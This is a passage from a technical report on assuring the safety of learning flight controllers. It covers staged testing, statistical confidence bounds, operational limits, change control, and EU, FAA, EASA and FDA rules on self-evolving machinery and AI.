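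These measures have become more urgent because attackers are using AI to write scripts for breaking into industrial controllers, according to a US advisory of 19 August 2026 described in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. Owners should therefore not count on their equipment being too obscure to attack.

### When safety and security conflict

A security measure can make a system less safe. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that security mechanisms may delay responses that have to be on time. If it takes 20 milliseconds to authenticate a sensor message, a controller that acts every 12.5 milliseconds cannot check each message before using it. In April 2026, CISA and other US agencies published a guide to continuous verification for industrial systems, and the guide takes such safety requirements into account (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Federal Partners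 Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*). The makers and owners of a system should settle the main conflicts between security and safety before putting it into use, because nobody will have time to debate them during an attack.

A lockdown meant to stop an intruder may also disable a protective function. If the example aircraft cuts off all communication between its computers, the monitor may be unable to release the parachute. A lockdown should never block the functions on an agreed list of those needed to prevent harm, such as the monitor, the fallback controller and the parachute. The makers should test each of these with the lockdown active.

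After damage, learning belongs on that list, even though it also gives attackers a way in. Suppose an alarm could mean either damage or an attack on an undamaged aircraft. Half of the damaged aircraft lose control if the controller stops learning, and one in twenty do if it continues. Assume also that an attack always succeeds if learning continues and always fails if it stops. Stopping is then safer only if more than about 31% of these alarms come from attacks. Nobody knows this percentage in advance, so the makers would do better to add independent sensors that can distinguish damage from false readings.

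Attackers may already be using the flaw that an urgent patch fixes, but the software's safety tests covered only the unpatched version. The FBI and its partners recommend installing patches during planned downtime, but accept that some flaws attackers are already using may need to be patched sooner. The owners of the example aircraft should disconnect the vulnerable function if tests have shown that the aircraft can fly safely without it. Otherwise, they should ground the aircraft until the makers have retested the patched software. An implant cannot stop working while its software is retested, so its makers should prepare and test a mode that keeps the treatment running with the radio link switched off.

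Quick recovery can also destroy evidence. At the Polish heat plant, resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs, which the manufacturer could not recover. System owners should have logs copied continuously to a separate recorder, so that operators can restore the system immediately without losing evidence.

Shutting down may itself be dangerous, and if every alarm causes a shutdown, an attacker only has to set off an alarm. The rule should name the safest available response for each phase of operation. For the example aircraft, it could be:

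| Phase | Response to a suspected attack |
|---|---|
| On the ground | Do not take off |
| Undamaged flight | Stop learning, restore the approved model and fly to the nearest suitable runway under conventional control |
| First moments after damage | Keep learning within the approved limits, using only sensors that agree |
| Steady flight after damage | Stop learning, keep the model that worked and land away from houses |

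The aircraft should determine which phase it is in without using any sensor or message that the alarm has flagged as suspect. Otherwise, an attacker could keep the learning switched on by making an undamaged aircraft appear damaged.

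## Testing before use and widening use in stages

The makers of the example aircraft cannot test the model it will learn after damage, so they have to test everything that produces that model or limits its effects, including the monitor and the fallback controller. They should start with tests in which a failure hurts nobody, and give the learned controller real control of the aircraft only after it passes them.

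### From simulation to full authority

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures across thousands of kinds of damage | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, overloaded computers, actuators at their limits | Real airflow, bending of the structure, weather |
| Running alongside the existing controller without authority | False starts and poor predictions on real sensor data | What the learned controller's own commands would have done |
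| Limited authority | How learned commands and the real aircraft affect each other | Faults that appear only with large commands |
| Wider use | Rare conditions and combinations of them | Failures that have not happened yet |

Testing starts in simulation because crashes do no damage there, and the makers can remove a different part of the aircraft in every run. The National Academies warn that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can be highly effective and still behave unstably enough to crash, and a simulator is the best place to discover that instability.

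Running a simulator for longer will not reveal failures caused by something it leaves out. Suppose it omits an electrical disturbance that occurs once in 10,000 flight hours and always makes the learning fail. A billion simulated hours would show no failures from this cause, but the real aircraft would have 100 per million flight hours, which is 20 times its allowance of five.

The makers can measure part of this gap by feeding the commands from a real flight into the simulator and comparing the simulated motion with the real one. A good match in undamaged flight is weak evidence that the simulator is right about the air flowing over a torn surface, so they also need flights over an empty range with a control surface deliberately locked, much as NASA simulated a jam on its F-15. The National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own requirements for the test data. They also suggest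 altering inputs that should not matter. For example, if changing the recorded date alters the aircraft's estimate of its rudder's effect, the model has learned a false connection.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real flight computer, and often the real actuators, control a simulated aircraft. This lets the makers measure the delays that can make learning unstable. They should also switch on everything that shares the computer's power supply, to look for electrical noise like that on the X-15.

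Next, the learned controller can run during real flights while the conventional controller flies the aircraft. If learning starts by mistake 288 times per million hours, as in the earlier example, about three false starts should occur in 10,000 hours.

This test cannot show what would have happened if the learned controller had been in charge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with safety monitors in driverless cars. If a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Somebody has to use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the model they use. In the example aircraft, the learned commands aren't carried out during the test, so any oscillation they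 would cause can't develop. The networks that made NASA's F-15 oscillate might have looked fine in such a test.

Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor whose logs count failures without giving their type can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when trying to be cautious. The example aircraft's logs should therefore separate missed dangers from false alarms, and record the software version and flight conditions for each.

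In the limited-authority stage, the learned controller moves the control surfaces for the first time, perhaps by up to 20% of their travel. The conventional controller may hide the learned controller's mistakes by correcting them, so the makers should count large corrections as well as losses of control. A control loop that is stable with small commands can still fail when the actuators reach their maximum rate, as happened on the X-15.

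The National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar situations used in testing resemble those that will arise in use. The owners should therefore plan the first period of use as a further test.

### How long a failure-free test has to last

Suppose losses of control happen independently, at a constant average rate. The chance of seeing none during a test is:

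e^(−rate × hours)

For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a controller with an unacceptable rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rate × hours) = 0.05

rate × hours = ln 20 ≈ 3

hours ≈ 3 ÷ rate

This gives 600,000 hours for the example aircraft's allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would take six years to fly that many hours.

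*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability requires starting with a belief about the rate and updating it with the test results.

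The test also rejects many acceptable controllers. A controller that fails at half the allowed rate has only a 22% chance of completing 600,000 hours without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance. After a single failure, the total needed rises to about 950,000 hours, provided nobody changes the controller.

Ordinary flying provides very little evidence about how the aircraft copes with damage, because damage that affects control happens only about once in 10,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the aircraft loses control in at most one in 20 such cases, the makers need 59 successful recoveries in a row. They will have to get most of these by damaging the aircraft on purpose in realistic ways.

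### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every hour as independent evidence. If 50 aircraft follow each other along one route on a calm morning, the owners may learn little more from those 50 hours than from one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, consider independence a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) more cautiously includes doubt about independence in the assessment.

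Test conditions also have to match later use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter safety, and note that one test vehicle cannot sample every region where a fleet will work. Formal proofs can also depend on this match. Li and colleagues describe a statistical monitor whose guarantees no longer hold if the data in use differ from its calibration data.

The last assumption is that the system does not change, which is false if it keeps learning. Suppose each aircraft keeps what it learns from one flight to the next, and its rate of losing control is 0.1 per million hours for the first 1,000 hours of learning, then 100 per million. A test of 600 aircraft for 1,000 hours each would very probably complete the required 600,000 hours without a failure. From the next hour, the fleet's rate would be 20 times the allowance.

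The example aircraft can avoid most of this problem by reloading its tested model before every flight. Each flight is then a new trial of the same starting model and learning rule, even though the parameters may change during the flight. If an aircraft kept its learned changes between flights, its makers would need separate evidence for controllers that had been learning for a short time and for those that had been learning for a long time.

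### The limits of testing

In the early 1990s, two papers showed how little testing could establish about the most critical software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

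Engineers could try to shorten testing by removing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Running the tests faster than real time helps with slow systems, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much.

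All of this assumed a constant chance of failure per input. Butler and Finelli add that if that chance changed over time, the system would need even more testing, because engineers would have to measure the chance separately for each point in the mission.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation should lead an observer to expect. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the system, their answer is:

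chance of no failure in the next period = past hours ÷ (past hours + future hours)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should give the system only an even chance of running another 10,000 hours without one. To expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer would essentially have to have expected them before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm to reliability. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. An online learner's updates raise the same difficulty, although they are not repairs, and the aircraft may make 80 updates in a second.

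Industries have dealt with these limits differently. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice and do not ask for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks, including statistical testing. The example aircraft's allowance is much looser than the figures in the classic papers, so testing could eventually show that the aircraft meets it. But that would mean flying over towns for six years without knowing whether the aircraft was safe enough, which would be unacceptable, so the owners need another way to begin.

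### Building confidence from early operation

One answer is to make a narrower claim at first. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) observe in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that a type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, after perhaps a thousand test flights. Those tests cannot support a claim about the whole lifetime, but they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet. The flights in those six months then provide evidence for the next, larger step.

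To calculate how large each step can be, Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version asks the assessor for only a few beliefs and then assumes the worst about everything else. In its simplest form, the assessor gives only *P*, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. The result is:

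chance of no accident = [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s* × *f*] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*]

Here *s* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far, and *f* is the chance that it would survive the coming period. The method uses the failure rate that gives the lowest chance of no accident. A fault that appears often would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden for longer, so the worst case lies between them. If *P* is 0.92 and the coming period is five times as long as the past one, the worst fault had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far and has a 16% chance of staying hidden during the next period, which makes the chance of no accident about 95%.

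The table applies Bishop and colleagues' results to a fleet that has flown 10,000 hours without an accident:

| Initial belief that there is no dangerous fault | Further hours with at least a 95% chance of no accident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 82% | 10,000 |
| 92% | 50,000 |
| 95% | 1,000,000 |

Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior knowledge would give the same fleet only a 17% chance of surviving the next 50,000 hours. The whole difference between 17% and 95% comes from the initial belief. Raising that belief from 92% to 95% makes the permitted period 20 times longer, but hardly anyone could justify claiming 95% rather than 92%.

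The method could therefore justify flying over towns too early. If the owners ground the fleet after the first loss of control, a 5% chance of one loss in 50,000 hours averages one per million hours. This is below the example aircraft's allowance, so the owners could argue for flying over towns after 10,000 hours instead of 600,000. With an initial belief of 50%, the average would be 25 per million hours, five times the allowance. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are often wrong, which is a good reason not to approve a route over a town on the basis of an initial belief.

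The method is safer to use for deciding how fast a fleet may grow when a crash would probably hurt nobody. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate for two years without an accident, which supports 95% confidence that the same fleet will operate for another ten years without one. If the owners then add ten vehicles a month, that period shrinks to ten months. If they add three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it never falls below about 15 months.

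These results hold only if the vehicles and their use stay the same, and a single accident removes the confidence completely. Bishop and colleagues find a high value of *P* plausible for simple safety systems in controlled places, but not for complex functions that depend on machine learning.

Evidence gathered in one set of conditions can sometimes be used in another, but it counts for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle moving from winter to summer driving, with an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In that example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones. The ratio depends on the figures chosen, and more winter driving eventually adds almost nothing. For the example aircraft, flights over the sea would not count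 even this much towards flights over a town without good reason to think that the town was no harder for its controller. Turbulence around tall buildings might make it harder.

### Testing the fixed safety layer

The makers can also collect evidence about the monitor and fallback controller, which do not learn. They can test them by deliberately sending dangerous commands thousands of times a day, without waiting for the learned controller to make a mistake.

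If the learned controller runs for 10,000 hours without producing a command that would have caused a loss of control, its rate of such commands could still be as high as 300 per million hours. To keep losses of control to five per million hours, the protection must miss no more than one in 60 of these commands. About 180 successful trials in a row would show this with 95% confidence, which is far less work than the 600,000 hours of flight needed to show the five-per-million rate directly.

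The 180 commands are hard to choose because nobody has seen the mistakes that the controller will make. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that when a learned component evolves, the failures that its safety subsystem has to tolerate also change. For instance, an early version of the controller might make 50 dangerous errors per million hours, most of them sudden, and the monitor might catch nine in ten. After more learning, the controller might make only 20, but most could be slow drifts, and the monitor might catch only half of the 20. The aircraft would then be less safe even though the controller had improved, because uncaught errors would have risen from five to ten per million hours.

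A monitor that checks whether the fallback could still recover the aircraft is less vulnerable to this than one that detects particular kinds of error. The makers should use another program to search for the commands that come closest to defeating the monitor, then test it with those. Trials on an intact aircraft, however many, can't replace the tests with deliberate damage, because damage may invalidate the monitor's model.

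### Limits on use

While the evidence is thin, the owners can reduce the harm that a failure would do. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the formula gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ losses of control per hour, which is 60 times the allowance. The parachute fails one time in ten. If the aircraft flies only over a nearly empty route, where a crash has a 0.001 chance of harming someone, the expected harm is:

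3 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.001 = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is within the limit of 10⁻⁷ that the makers derived for people on the ground. Over a town, where the chance of harm is 0.1, the same aircraft would have an expected harm of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 30 times the limit. Losses of control after damage add less than 2% to either figure.

The calculation can also be turned round to find how many failure-free hours the owners need before opening each kind of route:

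| Route | Chance that a crash harms someone | Failure-free hours needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test range | Almost none | None |
| Nearly empty route | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Open country | 0.01 | 32,000 |
| Town | 0.1 | 600,000 |

Five aircraft could fly the first 3,000 hours over a closed range in under four months, and 15 aircraft on nearly empty routes could add the next 29,000 hours in about a year. The service could therefore start earning money long before there was enough evidence to allow flights over a town.

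These figures depend on the parachute. Without it, the expected harm on the nearly empty route after 10,000 hours would be three times the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the parachute fails no more than one time in ten, the makers need 29 successful releases in a row, including some from a fast roll.

Place is only one of the things that the owners can limit:

| Limit | Example | Purpose |
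|---|---|---|
| Place | Sea, desert, then open country | Fewer people under the route |
| Time | Daylight, with no forecast of ice | Conditions close to those already tested |
| Speed | Slower cruising, with a margin above stalling speed | More time to respond |
| Energy | Less cargo and fuel | Less damage in a crash |
| Authority | 20% of control travel in undamaged flight | Smaller effects from a bad update |
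| Fleet size | Five aircraft at first | Fewer losses before somebody finds a fault |

The US aviation regulator has already proposed classifying areas by population density in its rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

Fleet size needs a separate limit because limiting the rate of harm per hour does not limit total harm. If the true rate of losing control were 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, a fleet of 50 aircraft would have a loss about every 12 days, and a fleet of five about every four months. A small fleet gives the owners time to understand one loss before the next. It also gathers evidence more slowly, so the owners should enlarge it as the upper bound on the loss rate falls.

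Limits can hide problems too. Flying an aircraft only in calm daylight gives no evidence about how it handles storms or darkness, however many hours it flies. When the owners relax a limit, they should change one thing at a time where possible and start again with a few aircraft.

### When to advance, hold or withdraw

The owners should write down the criteria for each decision before the stage begins. Later, customers may be waiting for a new route, and it will be tempting to call an awkward failure irrelevant. For the move from nearly empty routes to open country, the criteria might be:

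| Decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Advance | 32,000 failure-free hours across all seasons, 59 recoveries from deliberate damage and 29 parachute releases, all without a failure |
| Hold | Eight or more false starts of learning in 10,000 hours, or flight results outside the range the simulator predicted |
| Withdraw | Any loss of control that learning caused |

False starts are a useful warning because they should be much more common than losses of control. If about three are expected in 10,000 hours, eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. During a hold, the aircraft keep flying under their present limits while the makers look for the cause. If the cause could make the present route unsafe, the owners should withdraw the aircraft.

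A controller that meets its allowance has only about a 5% chance of failing in its first 10,000 hours, so a loss that early is strong evidence that something is wrong and justifies withdrawing the controller. Even such a controller will eventually fail, so after several million hours the owners should expect some losses and judge the rate instead.

Withdrawal also has to leave the aircraft in a safe condition. Over open country, the owners can switch learning off and keep flying, because the aircraft meets the harm limit there without it. Over a town, the aircraft does not meet the limit without learning, so they would also have to stop those flights. If the makers then correct the fault, they need to decide how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

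### Aurora's driverless lorries

Aurora Innovation, an American company, has widened the use of its self-driving lorries in stages since spring 2025. People can drive lorries, so this example does not show how staged use would work for tasks beyond human ability. According to Jacobs in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, the first software release covered daytime driving between Dallas and Houston. Later releases added night driving, the road west to El Paso, and then a 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix. By early 2026 the company had 30 lorries, ten of them driverless, and reported more than 250,000 driverless miles with a perfect safety record.

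Aurora's total reached 370,000 miles in April and nearly 440,000 by the end of June, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, counts ten driverless routes in July. Before Aurora added new routes, night driving or the new lorries, it completed a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system was acceptably safe.

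The lorry maker Paccar, one of Aurora's partners, also delayed a stage. Aurora's observer sat in the back at first, but Paccar soon asked for that person to sit behind the wheel while the vehicles still contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*. Aurora said that the observer did not operate the lorry, so a risk assessment should not count this person as reducing the risk. In July 2026 Aurora launched lorries from another maker, International, without the observer. Paccar and Volvo had not yet fully approved removing the observer from their own lorries.

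Aurora's mileage alone proves little about fatal accidents. American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, and Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a driverless vehicle would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe. Even an assessor who was already 90% sure that the vehicle was 100 times safer than that would need 69 million miles without a death. Aurora's miles also cover several software releases, so they don't test one unchanged system. The decision to expand therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case.

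The company planned to have 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026. Suppose its record was still perfect at 440,000 miles, and an assessor was 92% sure that the latest software had no dangerous fault, a generous assumption for a system of this kind. Bishop and colleagues' method would support 95% confidence that the record would stay perfect for the next 2.2 million miles. If each lorry drove 100,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover that distance in about 40 days.

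## Controlling later changes and meeting legal requirements

Once the example aircraft is in service, its makers will soon want to change it. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would have about ten cases a year of damage that affects control, and the makers could learn from each. Suppliers will also stop making certain sensors, and somebody will find a fault in the monitor. Any change may invalidate some of the evidence behind the approval, and the makers can't fly another 600,000 hours after each one. They need a procedure for deciding which changes to accept, and some of those changes will also need a regulator's approval.

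### Change control

The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the approved version.
2. State what may change, and how far.
3. Test each candidate for a new version.
4. Approve or reject it.
5. Keep a way back to the previous version.
6. Name the events that suspend learning.

A version number identifies fixed software but not an online learner, because two aircraft running the same software may have different parameters an hour after take-off. The record therefore has to include the starting model, the learning rule and its settings, the limits on each parameter, the monitor, the fallback controller, and the types of sensor and actuator the makers used in testing. For machinery on the ground, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes part of this record compulsory from 20 January 2027. A machine will have to identify the software it needs to operate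 safely and collect evidence of any change to that software.

The makers should state the permitted changes as numbers that a computer can check. Suppose the aircraft has two elevators that move together, each contributing 1.0 to its pitching acceleration, and the approved version never lets the controller's estimate of either contribution fall below 0.2. If the right elevator breaks off, the estimate for it can't go below 0.2, even though it now contributes nothing. The estimated total is then 1.2 but the actual total is 1.0, so the aircraft pitches only 83% as hard as it should.

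A lower limit of zero would remove this error but make false sensor data more dangerous. If false data led the controller to treat a working elevator as lost, its commands would make the aircraft pitch twice as hard as intended, compared with 1.67 times as hard with the limit at 0.2. Neither limit is obviously right, so the makers have to justify the one they choose and treat any later change to it as a new version.

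A candidate version can be better on average than the approved one and still be worse in some cases. Suppose that in 10,000 simulated cases of damage, the approved version loses 500 aircraft and the candidate loses 400. If the candidate saves 160 of the aircraft that the approved version lost, it must also lose 60 that the approved version saved. The makers should look at those 60 cases before release, especially if they all involve damage to the same part of the tail.

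They should compare each candidate with the original approved version as well as the latest one. A team might accept a slightly higher chance of losing a damaged aircraft in return for fewer false starts of learning. If it accepted one extra percentage point in each of five releases, the chance would double from 5% to 10%. Damage alone would then cause ten losses of control per million flight hours. The parachute fails one time in ten, so one of these would end in a crash, which is the most the aircraft's limit allows from all causes.

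The person who approves or rejects a candidate should not belong to the team that built it or be responsible for delivery dates. When rejecting a candidate, they should state what evidence is missing. Otherwise the team may resubmit the same version with a more persuasive report.

Going back to the previous version can fail too. That version may not work with a new type of sensor, or it may contain a security flaw that the latest version fixed. The makers therefore have to test the return as well as the update, and the aircraft should check the old version's signature as it would check any other. They also need to agree in advance what suspends learning:

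| Event | What stops | Who can lift the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter reaches its limit in undamaged flight | Learning on that aircraft | The makers, once they know the cause |
| A mechanic fits a different type of sensor or actuator | Learning on that aircraft | The makers, after testing the new part |
| The installed software does not match the record | All flights by that aircraft | The owners, after reinstalling the approved version |
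| Learning causes a loss of control | Learning across the fleet | The regulator, on the makers' evidence |

A suspension, like a withdrawal, must stop flights over towns. It should take effect before take-off or in undamaged flight. An aircraft that has just lost part of its tail should keep learning even if another aircraft's accident has suspended learning elsewhere.

### Changes that end with the flight and changes that last

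*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a learned component into data management, learning, verification and deployment. After deployment, engineers can update the component offline, or the system can update itself by learning online. Only offline updates leave time to verify the new model before it is used, so the makers of the example aircraft need different rules for the two kinds of change.

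If the aircraft deletes what it has learned at the end of each flight, a reviewer can approve the starting model, the learning rule and the limits once, in advance, and nobody has to approve the resulting parameters. Anything kept for the next flight is a lasting change and should go through all six steps, even if it stays on one aircraft. If an aircraft lowered its estimate of an elevator's effect by 3% per flight and kept the result, the estimate would be 26% lower after ten flights, although no single flight had made a large change.

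The aircraft should delete the adaptation but keep a recording of how it happened. After landing, engineers can inspect the tail and compare the real damage with what the controller learned. If the sensors were working, they can add the recording to the training data for the next candidate. The makers should not copy the learned parameters into other aircraft, because they describe an aircraft with a broken tail.

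Recordings from damaged flights are also biased, since they come mostly from aircraft that landed. If the fleet had ten cases of damage a year, with a 5% chance of losing control in each, a damaged aircraft would go out of control about once every two years. The makers would learn most from those flights, so every aircraft needs a recorder that can survive a crash.

### "Self-evolving" machinery in Europe

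Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves before selling them in the European Union. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the Machinery Regulation, lists six higher-risk categories that an independent body must assess. Four cover familiar hardware, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The other two cover safety components and systems built into machines, when these use machine learning to provide safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

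A safety function protects people from a risk, for example by stopping a robot when somebody comes too close. A learned program that only finds the robot's fastest route would not normally count as a safety function. Keeping learning out of safety functions is good engineering, and it may therefore also let a manufacturer avoid compulsory outside assessment.

The European Union limits what learning may do in these machines. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazard. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

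This allows learning, but the manufacturer has to show that every change the machine can make is harmless. That is far easier when the machine adjusts a few bounded numbers than when it adjusts a large network. The duty to keep the machine correctable is hard to interpret where people are too slow to correct anything. The text does not require a person to make the correction, so a fixed monitor might satisfy this duty.

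Nobody has settled whether "self-evolving" includes frozen models. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation does not define the term. It argues that a frozen network should count because its behaviour evolved during training and can be unpredictable even after learning stops. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so it would gain work if regulators adopted this broader reading.

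On the narrower reading, a frozen model does not evolve by itself, because its makers trained it and then stopped. Several of the regulation's requirements concern machines that change their own settings, which gives this reading some support. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems that provide safety functions, but lawmakers later replaced that wording with "self-evolving behaviour". They may have meant to leave out frozen models, or only to avoid an argument over the definition of AI, so the change is weaker evidence for the narrower reading.

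The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but the broader one fits the regulation's purpose, because a frozen model that fails to detect a worker can be as deadly as one that is still learning. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the maker of a frozen safety function would be wise to have it assessed. Both readings clearly cover safety functions that keep learning in use. A drawback of the broader reading is that it removes a legal reason to freeze a model that doesn't need to keep learning.

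The regulation also covers changes made after sale. A change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs certain additional protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory owner who raises a robot's learning limits could therefore become legally responsible for the robot's compliance.

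None of this applies to the example aircraft, because the regulation excludes aircraft. It could apply to a robot that loads cargo at the depot.

### The AI Act and its new timetable

Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system normally requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn after sale, however, changes that its provider determined in advance and described in the original technical documentation do not count as substantial. This exception would suit a bounded learner well. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort the data for later learning. An aircraft that favours right turns has a similar problem, because it learns little about left turns.

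These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national assessment arrangements were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in water and electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as implants.

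A type of system already on sale by the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This exemption is ambiguous for a system that learns, because its behaviour may change a lot while its design stays the same. A manufacturer that relies on the exemption should at least be able to show that the system's learning rule and limits have not changed since that date.

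The 2026 regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, makers of learning machinery will work under the requirements described above.

Aircraft were already outside the Act's main regime. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on feedback loops. The exemption for predetermined changes is in the Act's separate part on conformity assessment, so aviation rules may include it but don't have to.

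### Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the FAA expects existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers need new methods to show compliance. A designer can use data collected in service to train a new version but must show that each version is safe. The time this takes limits how often the designer can issue updates.

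Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI in advance, so assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA suggests that this may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring of performance or repeated certification. It gives this work a lower priority and in 2024 expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. No later version of the roadmap appears to have replaced this position by the end of 2026. The FAA also warns in *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine learning work, that traditional design assurance is not enough for systems that keep improving in service.

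The roadmap raises the question of why, if a runtime monitor's backup controller can guarantee safe flight, it shouldn't be used all the time. The makers of the example aircraft can answer that their conventional controller loses half of all damaged aircraft, while the learning one loses one in twenty. But that also means the backup can't guarantee safe flight after damage. The FAA would therefore have good reason to ask for direct evidence about the learning, however well the monitor performs in undamaged flight.

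Europe has made more progress on general rules for AI in aviation, but its rules are unfinished. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. As of September 2026, EASA had not published its responses to the public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

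The example aircraft does not fit the first proposal, because no person cooperates with its controller during the second after damage. It falls under EASA's Level 3, advanced automation, in which people have a limited real-time role or none. In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and took comments until August (EASA, 2026).

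That draft is a step towards aircraft that no person can control in time, but it is exploratory guidance, not a binding rule. It adds reinforcement learning, but this does not mean that a controller may learn in flight, because engineers can freeze the trained model before use, as Degrave and colleagues did. EASA's earlier guidance assumed that training had finished before approval.

### Approving a plan instead of each change

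The US Food and Drug Administration has a more developed way to deal with change. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes, which should be few and specific
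- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The plan should also say whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between patients, and whether software will make the change automatically. For example, the maker of an implant that detects seizures might plan to adjust the detection threshold to each patient. The plan would set the threshold's allowed range and specify how many seizures and false alarms the implant must classify correctly before a new threshold takes effect. The maker would have to apply again if it later wanted the implant to treat a different disease.

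This approach suits lasting changes to the example aircraft, such as a yearly update of the starting model with data from damaged flights. It suits learning in flight less well, because the protocol requires each change to pass tests before use. An implant can keep its old threshold while it waits for more data, but the damaged aircraft has to act on an untested model within a second. For learning in flight, a regulator would therefore have to approve the whole permitted range of parameters in advance.

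### Functional safety standards

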